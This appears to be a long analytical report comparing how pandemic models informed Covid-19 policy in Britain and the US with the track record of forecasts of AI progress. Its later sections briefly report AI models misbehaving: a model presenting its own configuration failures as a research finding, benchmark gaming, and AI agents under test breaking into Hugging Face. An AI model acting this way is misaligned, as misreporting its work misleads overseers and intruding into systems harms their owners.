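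The experiments suggest replacing "considerably larger or smaller" with the model's interval and its results under other plausible assumptions.

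## How governments used the models

The evidence on whether an estimate changed what a government did comes from minutes, emails and messages from early 2020, and from what participants later told inquiries and interviewers. Experiments on trust cannot provide this evidence. Britain's record is unusually full because the UK Covid-19 Inquiry had legal powers to demand documents and testimony.

### Britain from late January to 23 March 2020

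Much of the account below comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 21 November 2023* (2023), which records the evidence of Chris Whitty, who co-chaired SAGE with Vallance. On 28 January Whitty told a Downing Street adviser by email that either China would contain the virus and Britain would see a few imported cases, or there would be a pandemic that Britain could delay but not stop. He feared that officials would otherwise plan for something in between.

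SAGE met the same day and endorsed two conditions, either of which should lead the government to change its approach: sustained transmission outside China or a severe British case. These conditions worked poorly as triggers because nobody had specified what the government would do once they were met. When the Inquiry's counsel asked what it would have done, Whitty suggested it would have considered border measures and prepared for an economic shock.

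The table continues the sequence. Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, described the late-February warning about hospitals in evidence covered by openDemocracy's *Government’s pandemic modellers ‘weren’t given key policy information’*. In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the Inquiry's chair, Hallett (2025), quotes Johnson's account of his conversation with Whitty. Most of the mid-March entries come from SAGE's minutes.

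| Date (2020) | What advisers reported | What ministers understood or decided |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | Whitty tells the Cabinet that China may have ten times its 60,000 published cases | Ministers see a serious threat, but Whitty suspects that most do not grasp how fast it could grow |
| 18 February | An official tells COBR, the government's emergency committee, that a clear plan for the whole government still needs work | Containment remains the policy |
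| 21 February | Ferguson tells Whitty that a British epidemic is a matter of when, not if | Containment remains the policy |
| End of February | SPI-M-O expects the epidemic to overwhelm the health service | After talking to Whitty on the 28th, Johnson sees that science cannot settle many of the decisions |
| 2–3 March | Vallance puts the chance of the reasonable worst case at one in five | The government publishes an action plan that begins with containment |
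| 13 March | SAGE concludes that Britain has more cases than it had thought | The government asks people with symptoms to isolate |
| 16 March | SAGE gives a doubling time of 5–6 days, and Imperial publishes *Report 9* | Johnson asks everyone to avoid pubs and offices |
| 18 March | SAGE advises closing schools | The government announces that schools will close |
| 20 March | SPI-M-O shortens the doubling time to 3–5 days | The government closes pubs and restaurants |
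| 23 March | SAGE gives a doubling time of 3–4 days | The government bans non-essential contact |

According to the Cabinet minutes of 14 February, Whitty said that if the virus became widespread in Britain, there were plans that could slow it down. He already thought a pandemic was more likely than not, and he deliberately said "slow" rather than "stop". A minister could still reasonably have concluded that the government was ready, but four days later the official responsible for planning said it was not.

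Whitty told the Inquiry that he had found it surprisingly hard to convey "the extraordinary power of exponential growth", given how many politicians and officials have studied economics. The action plan shows how easily a government can lose time this way. The health secretary commissioned it on 10 February, and the government published it 22 days later. An epidemic that doubles every four days grows about 45-fold in that time. Whitty conceded that containment was at or near its end by the time the plan came out. He still defended publishing it, because every change needed agreement from all departments and all four UK nations.

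Officials also spent time asking how likely the reasonable worst case was. Vallance said one in five on 2 March, and the note of a meeting with the chancellor on 8 March gives 10%. Whitty thinks such answers misled people. The scenario assumed that nobody would respond to the epidemic, so an honest adviser had to call it very unlikely, "and then everyone relaxes". The odds were also little help in choosing a policy. Ministers needed to know whether hospitals would cope under the measures they were considering. *Report 9* estimated that even under the most effective mitigation policy, demand would exceed hospitals' emergency capacity at least eightfold.

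### What changed the policy in mid-March

The evidence is mixed on the popular explanation that *Report 9* frightened ministers into a lockdown. The timing fits, and the Government Office for Science has named modelling of critical care as one of three things that changed SAGE's understanding in the week before 16 March. But Medley says the threat to hospitals was clear two weeks before the report came out, and the stay-at-home order of 23 March went further than any policy in the report's tables.

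Whitty agreed with the Inquiry's counsel that data on cases, likely deaths and pressure on hospitals had driven the change, and added, "Data trumps models every time." But data and models are less distinct than that suggests. When counsel insisted that Ferguson's January estimate of cases in Wuhan was simple arithmetic and not modelling, Whitty replied, "That sounds like a model to me." The number of patients in intensive care mostly reflects infections from weeks earlier, so using it to conclude that London could run out of beds in early April requires assuming a doubling time and a delay.

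The most likely account combines the two explanations. SAGE concluded from new hospital data that the epidemic was further along than it had thought, simple calculations showed how soon the government had to act, and *Report 9* argued that mitigation would not be enough. It is hard to tell how much each mattered because all three reached the same few people within days of each other.

Others argue that the advice was clear and the government was slow. Whitty's January email supports this, and he told the Inquiry that the centre of government had not reacted as it would have reacted to an equally serious threat of another kind. But the written advice was weaker. SAGE's minutes of 25 February record only a need for worst-case planning in the health service. When counsel asked Medley why the modellers had not just said that hospitals would be overwhelmed, if they knew it, he said that was a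 question for the people who wrote the minutes.

Whitty was similarly cautious in an exchange with Ferguson on 21 February. He responded to Ferguson's warning by saying that the debate belonged inside SAGE, and that the implications of Britain being the first country to abandon containment were "non trivial". Whitty recalled that Britain had confirmed fewer than ten cases and no deaths at that point. He told the Inquiry that he had already thought Ferguson was probably right.

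The advisers were also late in some respects. SAGE overestimated the epidemic's doubling time until 23 March. John Edmunds told the Inquiry that SPI-M-O had been slow to model lockdowns in detail because he was unsure that such measures were politically acceptable. Leon Danon, another member, thought that modellers from two London universities had dominated the group, making its advice less robust. Whitty accepts that SAGE answered too narrow a question about sports matches and concerts. It compared the risk of infection in a stadium with that in a pub, and overlooked what people would conclude about the danger if the government let stadiums fill. Morning Star's *Britain locked down too late, Professor Chris Whitty tells Covid inquiry* (2023) reports that he also conceded the lockdown came too late, while pointing out that nobody had previously used the law to lock down a whole society.

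The criticism that the government acted slowly applies best to February, when several scientists expected an epidemic and the government had no finished plan for one. In the first half of March, SAGE underestimated both the size and the speed of the epidemic, so the criticism that its advice came late applies to that period.

### What testimony given years later can establish

Whitty gave this evidence more than three and a half years after the events. Asked whether he had received a paper on contact tracing in February 2020, he said it would be "optimistic" to expect to remember. Emails and minutes are better evidence for dates and numbers. Testimony is more useful for what the documents leave out, such as Whitty's reasons for resisting Ferguson, or his point that a bland Cabinet minute does not prove the presentation was bland. Testimony is also more believable when it counts against the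 witness, as Whitty's remarks on stadiums do.

However, Whitty, like Vallance before him, may have merged two events in memory. Both recalled SAGE correcting its estimates of the epidemic's size and speed together in mid-March, but according to the minutes, SAGE did not correct its estimate of speed until 23 March. Whitty was also agreeing to an account that counsel had just put to him, which is weaker evidence than if he had volunteered it.

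Whitty doubts that different warnings in February would have changed the outcome. He may be right, but no testimony or document can prove it, or establish what Johnson would have done without *Report 9*.

### Modellers without a stated policy

Medley's main complaint was that the government did not tell modellers which policies it was considering or what it would count as success. "We cannot make a policy-neutral model," he said. To project hospital admissions in April, a modeller needs a value of β for April, which depends on government policy. If the government does not say what it plans to do, the modeller has to guess. According to Medley, Britain's only strategy for an epidemic before 2020 was to let it pass in one wave. In February and March 2020, he had the impression that ministers were making up a new strategy "on the hoof".

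Edmunds and his colleagues spent little time modelling lockdowns in early March because ministers had shown no sign of wanting one. Ministers therefore had few detailed results that might have made them consider a lockdown, and both groups may have considered fewer options as a result.

Hallett found that information flowed only one way, from SAGE to ministers. Whitty and Vallance were careful not to repeat ministers' discussions to SAGE. This protected its independence but left its members unsure whether anyone had used their work. One member, the psychologist James Rubin, said advice seemed to vanish "into a black hole". Officials' questions were often too detailed to answer from the evidence, and requests to model very specific scenarios overwhelmed SPI-M-O.

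The situation improved around the start of 2021, when Cabinet Office officials began attending the modellers' meetings. According to openDemocracy, the modellers gathered that the government wanted to avoid another major surge in the next six months. They could then advise it to lift restrictions slowly and in order, leaving time to see the effect of each step in the data before taking the next. Matt Keeling, a modeller at the University of Warwick, called this the first real marriage of science and policy.

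Modellers can know which policies ministers are considering without losing their independence, because they can estimate a policy's effects without endorsing it. A greater danger is that they will study only the policies ministers already favour. An official list of options would help most if it included some that ministers had ruled out.

Some ministers could not follow the modellers' answers, so asking better questions would not have helped them. Vallance wrote in his private notes on 22 July 2020, four months into the crisis, that Johnson had struggled with doubling times and "just couldn't get it". Vallance was tired and recording his own impressions, but he wrote them down at the time. Hallett found that other ministers had similar difficulties, and that many treated scenarios as forecasts. SPI-M-O wrote explanatory papers and lent two of its members to the Cabinet Office's COVID-19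 taskforce, but the misunderstandings persisted.

### The harms that nobody estimated

SAGE could tell ministers how many people might die, but not the economic cost of restrictions. Hallett found that the government had no equivalent body for economics and relied on the Treasury, which had no existing model of how a pandemic would affect the economy. The Treasury studied individual measures, such as the effect of closing schools on parents' work, but never estimated the overall cost of having a lockdown or of not having one.

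The gap remained in autumn 2020. In September, a briefing paper for the chancellor described a proposed short lockdown as "catastrophic" for the economy, without analysing the economic effects if infections kept rising. In October, Johnson wrote that he wanted to see "some SERIOUS economic analysis".

SAGE, which critics sometimes blame for this, had no remit to advise on the economy. The BBC's *Between emergencies, you have to kind of elbow your way in* quotes Whitty's reply that adding two economists would not have made SAGE competent in economics. Officials discussed an economic version of SAGE in June 2020 but dropped the idea because they thought the Treasury had the necessary skills. Hallett calls that confidence misplaced. Scotland introduced a framework in April 2020 for weighing economic and social harms alongside health harms, but Hallett found little substantive economic modelling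 in any of the four nations.

Clare Lombardelli, then the Treasury's chief economic adviser, argued that there were too many unknowns to estimate the economic cost of a lockdown reliably. The cost was indeed hard to estimate, because many frightened people would have stopped going out even without a lockdown. But epidemiologists didn't know how people would behave either. Ferguson's team assumed values for that behaviour and published the results, and the Treasury could have done the same with a range of assumptions. Without any estimate of the cost, ministers could not judge how probable a disaster had to be to justify a lockdown.

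Hallett wants the government to try to develop a single model that combines epidemiology, health and economics. Lombardelli thought this unworkable, and a combined model would certainly be harder to check. The Treasury's record is not encouraging either. In 2021 it altered a simple epidemic model meant for teaching. This worried Angela McLean, SPI-M-O's executive co-chair, who had already found "very substantial flaws" in another Treasury model. For the first weeks of a crisis, rough estimates of both options from separate teams seem more achievable.

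### The Inquiry's recommendations and the government's reply

Hallett concluded that SAGE had given high-quality advice and that its consensus process had worked. She cited Medley's estimate that the process delayed advice by two days at most. Ferguson described weeks of delay over the infection fatality rate. Both may be right, since agreeing on a statement takes much less time than waiting for a second team's estimate. Even a two-day delay lets infections grow by about 40% when they are doubling every four days.

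Jonathan Van-Tam, a deputy chief medical officer, defended consensus by arguing that a prime minister who heard several opinions would ask which expert to believe. Hallett largely accepted this, but she found that SAGE's minutes had left out minority views and only occasionally stated a level of confidence. She wants future minutes to give the group's confidence, explain what causes the uncertainty and set out a range of options.

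None of this is among her 19 formal recommendations. The five in her chapter on advice call for:

- an independent chief medical officer for Northern Ireland
- seats at SAGE for the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments from the start of an emergency
- an open register of experts
- early publication of scientific, economic and social advice
- clear terms for advisers, including pay and help with security

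In a later chapter, Hallett also recommends setting up central taskforces to commission and combine advice. Her proposals on confidence levels, training for ministers and economic modelling appear in the text but not among her formal recommendations. The UK Government (2026) responded in detail only to the formal recommendations and passed the rest to policy teams "for consideration".

The response, published on 25 March 2026, broadly accepts the recommendations. The Government Office for Science will update its register of experts in 2026 and revise advisers' terms by 2027. The government had already written rules for a taskforce and tested parts of it in a national pandemic exercise in autumn 2025.

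Its commitment on publication is weaker. It promises to release SAGE's papers as soon as practicable, but says a future government could withhold advice if sharing it might cause "unintended or harmful outcomes". In 2020 the government published no SAGE papers until 20 March and no minutes until 29 May, partly because it wanted confidentiality while ministers considered their options. A future government could probably use the new exception to delay publication for the same reason.

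### Forecasts at the White House

In the United States, models reached the public largely through televised White House briefings. On 16 March 2020 the White House asked Americans to avoid gatherings of more than ten people for 15 days. On 29 March President Donald Trump extended these guidelines to the end of April and cited an estimate that 2.2 million people would die if nothing were done, which matches the figure in *Report 9*.

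Two days later Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House coronavirus task force, presented a chart showing 1.5 to 2.2 million deaths without restrictions and 100,000 to 240,000 with them. She also showed IHME's forecast of daily deaths. The White House did not publish how it calculated the lower range, which was higher than IHME's central forecast of 81,114 deaths on 25 March. Trump had already extended the guidelines, so the chart served to explain that decision. The estimates may still have influenced him, because his advisers had shown him projections before he made it.

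On 5 May the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president, posted a chart of daily deaths that compared the recorded numbers with several of IHME's forecasts. It also included a curve labelled "cubic fit", which fell almost to zero by mid-May. A cubic curve has the form

$$y = a + bt + ct^2 + dt^3$$

The analyst chooses the four constants so that the curve fits the data as closely as possible. None of them represents infection, immunity or contact between people. The curve can smooth out irregular reporting within the period the data cover, but beyond that period the t³ term soon dominates and the curve rises or falls steeply, regardless of what the epidemic is doing.

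Kevin Hassett, the White House economist responsible for the curve, said that it was a way of smoothing data, not a forecast. But the line continued past the last recorded deaths, so readers took it for a forecast. In mid-May, more than 1,000 Americans a day were still dying of COVID-19. According to press reports, some officials treated the curve as support for reopening the economy. The White House had published its reopening guidelines on 16 April, almost three weeks before the chart came out, so the curve cannot have prompted them, but it may have reassured people who already wanted to reopen.

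Some states used models for more practical purposes. Officials in Hawaii used them to plan hospital capacity and quarantine facilities and to inform the public, according to *Mitigation Planning and Policies Informed by COVID-19 Modeling*, a case study based on its authors' own experience. The paper stresses the value of models tailored to local conditions.

### What modellers and officials found useful

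*The future of pandemic modeling in support of decision making* (Moran, Lopez and Del Valle, 2025) draws on interviews with 85 people in 14 countries about the challenges they had faced, the lessons they had learned and whether the world was better prepared. The researchers recruited interviewees through their own contacts and those contacts' suggestions, so most worked in Western countries. Only 15 were decision-makers, compared with 44 at universities or research institutes, so the study gives better evidence about modellers than about the officials they served.

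Many interviewees, including some forecasters, found projections of what would happen under different policies more useful than forecasts. One likened early forecasting to "crystal ball-gazing". Another thought it pointless to forecast before anyone had a reliable nowcast. A third warned that if modellers predict when cases will peak, officials may lift restrictions soon afterwards, assuming there will be no second peak.

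These are opinions about usefulness, and the study did not test whether projections improved decisions. Modellers also have a reason to prefer projections, since events can rarely prove a projection wrong. Still, the preference fits Britain in mid-March, when ministers most needed to know how each policy would affect hospitals.

Data problems came up most often, in 35% of interviews. Local officials complained that statewide forecasts were of little use in internally varied states such as California, Texas or New Mexico. One interviewee described a project that did give rural areas their own forecasts, with a paid team of modellers who had known the decision-makers for years and adapted the models with them. A modeller elsewhere made the same complaint as Medley: "We ended up guessing what interventions might be considered." A policymaker said the public wanted a straightforward account of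 what to expect and had no interest in uncertainty bands. That may well be true, but the experiments on trust suggest that giving people a range would have done little harm.

In the study, 29 of the 68 people who answered the question (43%) thought the world was better prepared for another pandemic. Eight said it was not, and the rest were unsure or gave mixed answers. Decision-makers tended to be more optimistic than modellers.

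*How does policy modelling work in practice* (Hadley, Rich and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 27 modellers, advisers and officials in 13 countries to compare how modellers worked with their governments. Japan's health ministry brought modellers in-house during the first wave, while South Korea relied on an influential infectious-disease specialist to connect separate teams with the government. The study rates the British government's interaction with modellers as high because several of them sat on SAGE, the main advisory committee, throughout. Medley's evidence suggests that membership is an incomplete measure of interaction, since a modeller can sit on SAGE and still not know what ministers are considering.

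*Modelling practices, data provisioning, sharing and dissemination needs for pandemic decision-making* concludes that modelling substantially informed decisions at public health agencies in four European countries. It bases this partly on how often policy documents cited modelling studies, and studies of the effects of restrictions were among the most cited. A citation shows that officials knew of a study, but they may have cited it to support a decision they had already made. Many of the formal advisory committees formed later in the pandemic. In the first months, when uncertainty was greatest, researchers across Europe exchanged estimates and methods through informal networks, many of which had grown out of earlier projects funded by the European Commission.

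## The accuracy of forecasts about AI progress

Forecasters of AI progress have a track record, because the outcomes of some questions they answered from 2022 onwards are now known. In March 2020, forecasters had no track record on COVID-19 because the disease was new.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a tournament the institute held in 2022. The institute put 172 questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change to 169 subject experts and superforecasters. By the time of the review, the outcomes of 38 questions were known. The table shows the probabilities that each group gave to the results AI systems later achieved on three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

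| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The four underestimates are closer to one mistake than to four, because the same improvement in language models raised all four results. Across the 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were about equally accurate.

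The forecasters were too optimistic about clean hydrogen and carbon capture, so they did not underestimate technology in general. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster $4.50, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

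### The expert panel on AI

The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys its members repeatedly. For LEAP's *Wave 2*, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered questions between 18 August and 15 September 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize.

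A single probability for 2040 gives little information about timing. If the median expert thought the chance was the same every year, 60% by 2040 would imply about 6% a year. An expert who expected AI to keep improving would have put more of the 60% in the later years than that.

Murphy and colleagues found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company leaders. The experts also disagreed a lot, which the median doesn't show. Differences between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

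Some of the panel's questions, such as one about AI's effect on society by 2040, will take years to resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the new dates the panel gave for artificial general intelligence in June 2026. Such revisions show what experts now believe, but nobody can score their accuracy yet.

### How METR fits the time horizon

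Many forecasts of AI progress rely on a measure from METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) define a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then gives the same tasks to the model. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, it then fits a logistic curve, which relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. For a task that takes people a time t, the curve can be written as

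$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

Here h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5. These imply a b of about 0.8, which gives GPT-5 a 26% chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours.

The curve has only these two parameters, so its shape restricts the results, much as IHME's symmetric bell curve did. METR (2026) notes that a model can improve on long tasks yet get a shorter 80% horizon. Better results on long tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve implies more failures on short tasks.

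Users often need AI to succeed much more than half the time. With the figures above, the curve would put GPT-5's 99% horizon at about 30 seconds, but that extrapolates far beyond the data. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### How the estimate changed

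Ziegler and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster from 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time were shorter. ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put it at around 135 days for 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, gives growth of about 10-fold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The table also uses a horizon quoted in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) and figures from METR's November update reported in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

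| Date | Model | 50% horizon | Estimated doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 50 minutes | 7 months |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 4.4 months |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 50 minutes | 3.6 months |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About a working week | 3.6 months |

Extending the trend of doubling every seven months from March 2025 would have given a horizon of about six hours by November 2026. The measured horizon was about 40 hours, more than six times as long. The starting point was right, so almost all of the error came from the growth rate. A wrong doubling time causes the same kind of error in an epidemic forecast.

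Forecasts of faster progress were also wrong. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5's horizon that month was a little over two hours. The forum post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once a training method called reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Growth had not slowed by November 2026, but the prediction also covers 2027.

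### Weaknesses shared with early case counts

If the human times were all wrong by the same factor, the doubling time of the horizon would still be unbiased, just as an epidemic's doubling time is when a constant share of cases is detected. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for mistakes in the human times. These can be wrong because METR averages only the successful attempts, some tasks have very few attempts, and METR has to estimate the time for tasks that nobody completed. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a plausible systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

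A bias that changes with task length is more serious, as a change in testing was in March 2020. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, and if horizons that rose 10-fold based on METR's completion times rose 12.5-fold based on a typical expert's, the true doubling time would be 9% shorter than the measured one.

Companies' models can also improve on the test faster than they improve in general. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models at the time, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. Many of those tasks involved cybersecurity or training machine-learning models, which companies were deliberately training their models to do. The growth in COVID-19 testing in March 2020 also made measured growth misleading,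 but AI models really do get better at the tasks they are trained on, so their measured growth is misleading only when applied to other work.

METR has also run short of suitable tasks, as British laboratories ran short of tests. Most tasks in the original set took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. METR has since added longer tasks, but timing people on tasks that last weeks is slow and expensive, and the November set relies on estimates of how long its longest tasks take. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

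A steady doubling time for AI time horizons does not mean that AI is gaining ability at a steady rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are 10-fold increases. This problem does not arise in an epidemic, where every doubling means twice as many infected people.

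### How AI 2027's predictions for 2025 turned out

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described month by month how AI might progress to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by the end of 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, though their median dates were somewhat later. The scenario contained many numerical predictions, so Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both helped write it, could grade its first months. Their *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) measured the pace of progress relative to the scenario. A pace of 0.5 means that something predicted to take six months took a year.

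"Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions" estimates that AI progress was about 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario predicted. The scenario's clearest error was on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. Respondents to a separate survey also overestimated progress on the benchmark, predicting a best score of 88% by the end of the year, when the actual figure was 81%.

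Financial results were harder to predict. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with a prediction of $18 billion, while the survey's respondents had expected AI companies to earn about half of what they did. But OpenAI didn't reach a value of $500 billion until October 2025, whereas companies in the scenario reached it in June.

The score for the time-horizon forecast depends on which curve is used. Progress was at 66% of the pace shown in the graph published with the scenario, but that graph contained an error. Progress was at 104% of the pace in a central run of the model that the graph was supposed to represent. Lifland and Kokotajlo report both figures, but a forecast that readers saw should be scored as published.

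The overall grade also depends on how they averaged. It was 58% to 66% when averaged over categories and 75% to 84% over individual predictions. They preferred the lower range, which was less flattering to them. By July 2026, with more data, they had raised their estimate to about 75%. At 65% of the scenario's pace, its events of 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, they would run from August 2027 to the end of 2028.

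The forecasters judged most of AI 2027's qualitative predictions for 2025 to be on pace, but these were easier to get right than the quantitative ones. One was that AI personal assistants would "struggle to get widespread usage", and the scenario gave no number of users that would have proved it wrong. The forecasters also chose what to predict and graded the results themselves. Even so, the quantitative results clearly show that they overestimated the pace of progress in 2025.

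### Why the same group shortened its timelines

During 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, moved its dates several times. These were changes of opinion, and no event has yet tested the new dates. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company with an Automated Coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using the AI.

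In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote that their reliance on time horizons had "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knew what horizon would amount to full automation of coding. They added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up engineers' work. Their forecast dates hardly changed, and they felt somewhat more confident in them.

That confidence lasted less than three months. From August to October, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On an index of benchmark results, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps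 80% of the speed-up.

From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise have been. Even Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now think that an AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo had given only even odds of this happening before 2029.

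They reached the new dates in two ways. Extending recent trends in several measures gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also took the simulated futures from their existing model, kept only those in which the speed-up had reached 1.7 by November 2026, and got a median of February 2027. But this earliest date relies on a model that had treated those futures as very unlikely, and they had not worked out why it was wrong.

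The failed forecast is also harder to score than a forecast of deaths, because the outcome is itself an estimate, closer to a nowcast than a recorded count. METR's figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the data, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from every developer. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

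Other people also revised their predicted dates. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) wrote that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounded. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists several more people who revised their views, along with many sceptics. These revisions add little independent evidence because most of these people were responding to the same METR report, much as the experts surveyed in 2020 may have relied on the same published models.

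### Benchmarks and real work

A forecast can be right about a benchmark and still mislead people about what AI can do at work. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Staff graded the results by the standard they apply to one another's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average.

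They count 65% as a failure, because a person would still have to find and fix every mistake. Some of the mistakes were serious. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. AI did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement.

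*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models in November. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. A forecaster who had predicted the index perfectly would therefore have missed the 17-point difference in their work.

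No model passed, partly because of how Epoch picks its tasks. Epoch had dropped a task on making basic charts because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try and Epoch had started to automate that work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI can do, models will keep failing the remaining ones, however fast they improve.

METR found a similar gap in its own tests, where models did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole than when a program checked the answers.

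### AI systems as forecasters

If AI systems could forecast as well as the best people, a government could get forecasts within minutes of an emergency. Some researchers have claimed that language models already match superforecasters, but they tested the models on past events, whose outcomes may have been in the training data. To prevent this, Zhang, Tetlock and their co-authors built ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions about events that have not happened when the forecasters answer.

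Skilled human forecasters were still more accurate than AI systems in spring 2026. In a Metaculus tournament, a team of ten professionals answered 99 of the 297 questions set for AI systems and beat the best of those systems. Professionals had also outscored AI systems in four quarterly tournaments between mid-2024 and mid-2025, with the widest margin in the last. Companies have released much stronger models since the spring, so the gap may have narrowed or closed.

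Forecasters also disagree about when AI will overtake them. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published a LEAP survey that asked superforecasters when AI would beat their benchmark score. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the institute's summary made the superforecasters sound more optimistic about AI than the full report did. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. It argues for combining superforecasters with AI. That would be sensible in an emergency even if AI were slightly better on average, as long as the two made different mistakes.

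### Steady progress and sudden events

Almost all the resolved questions about AI concern quantities that rise fairly steadily, such as test scores and revenue. None of the questions above concerned how fast an incident would spread or how many computers it would affect.

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the rule of continuing the trend. The institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events, which did not occur, or about quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change works well on such questions but is useless at the start of a crisis.

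It is also hard to tell from a few years without disasters who judges rare dangers well. A forecaster who gives ten unrelated disasters a 5% chance each is predicting a 60% chance that none happens, while one who gives them a 1% chance each is predicting a 90% chance. If none happens, the second forecaster looks only slightly better, although the two would recommend very different precautions. Consistent with this, tournament participants who had been accurate on the resolved questions were no more or less worried about catastrophes by 2100 than those who had not. The next large group of questions will not resolve until 2030.

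## Forecasting in the AI incidents of 2026

Forecasters had much less time during four events in 2026 than they have when following the steady trends in AI progress. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In November, a run of technology failures at large organisations led some people to suspect AI. By then, more than twice as many software flaws had been recorded in 2026 as in all of 2025. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet.

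### What four selected cases can show

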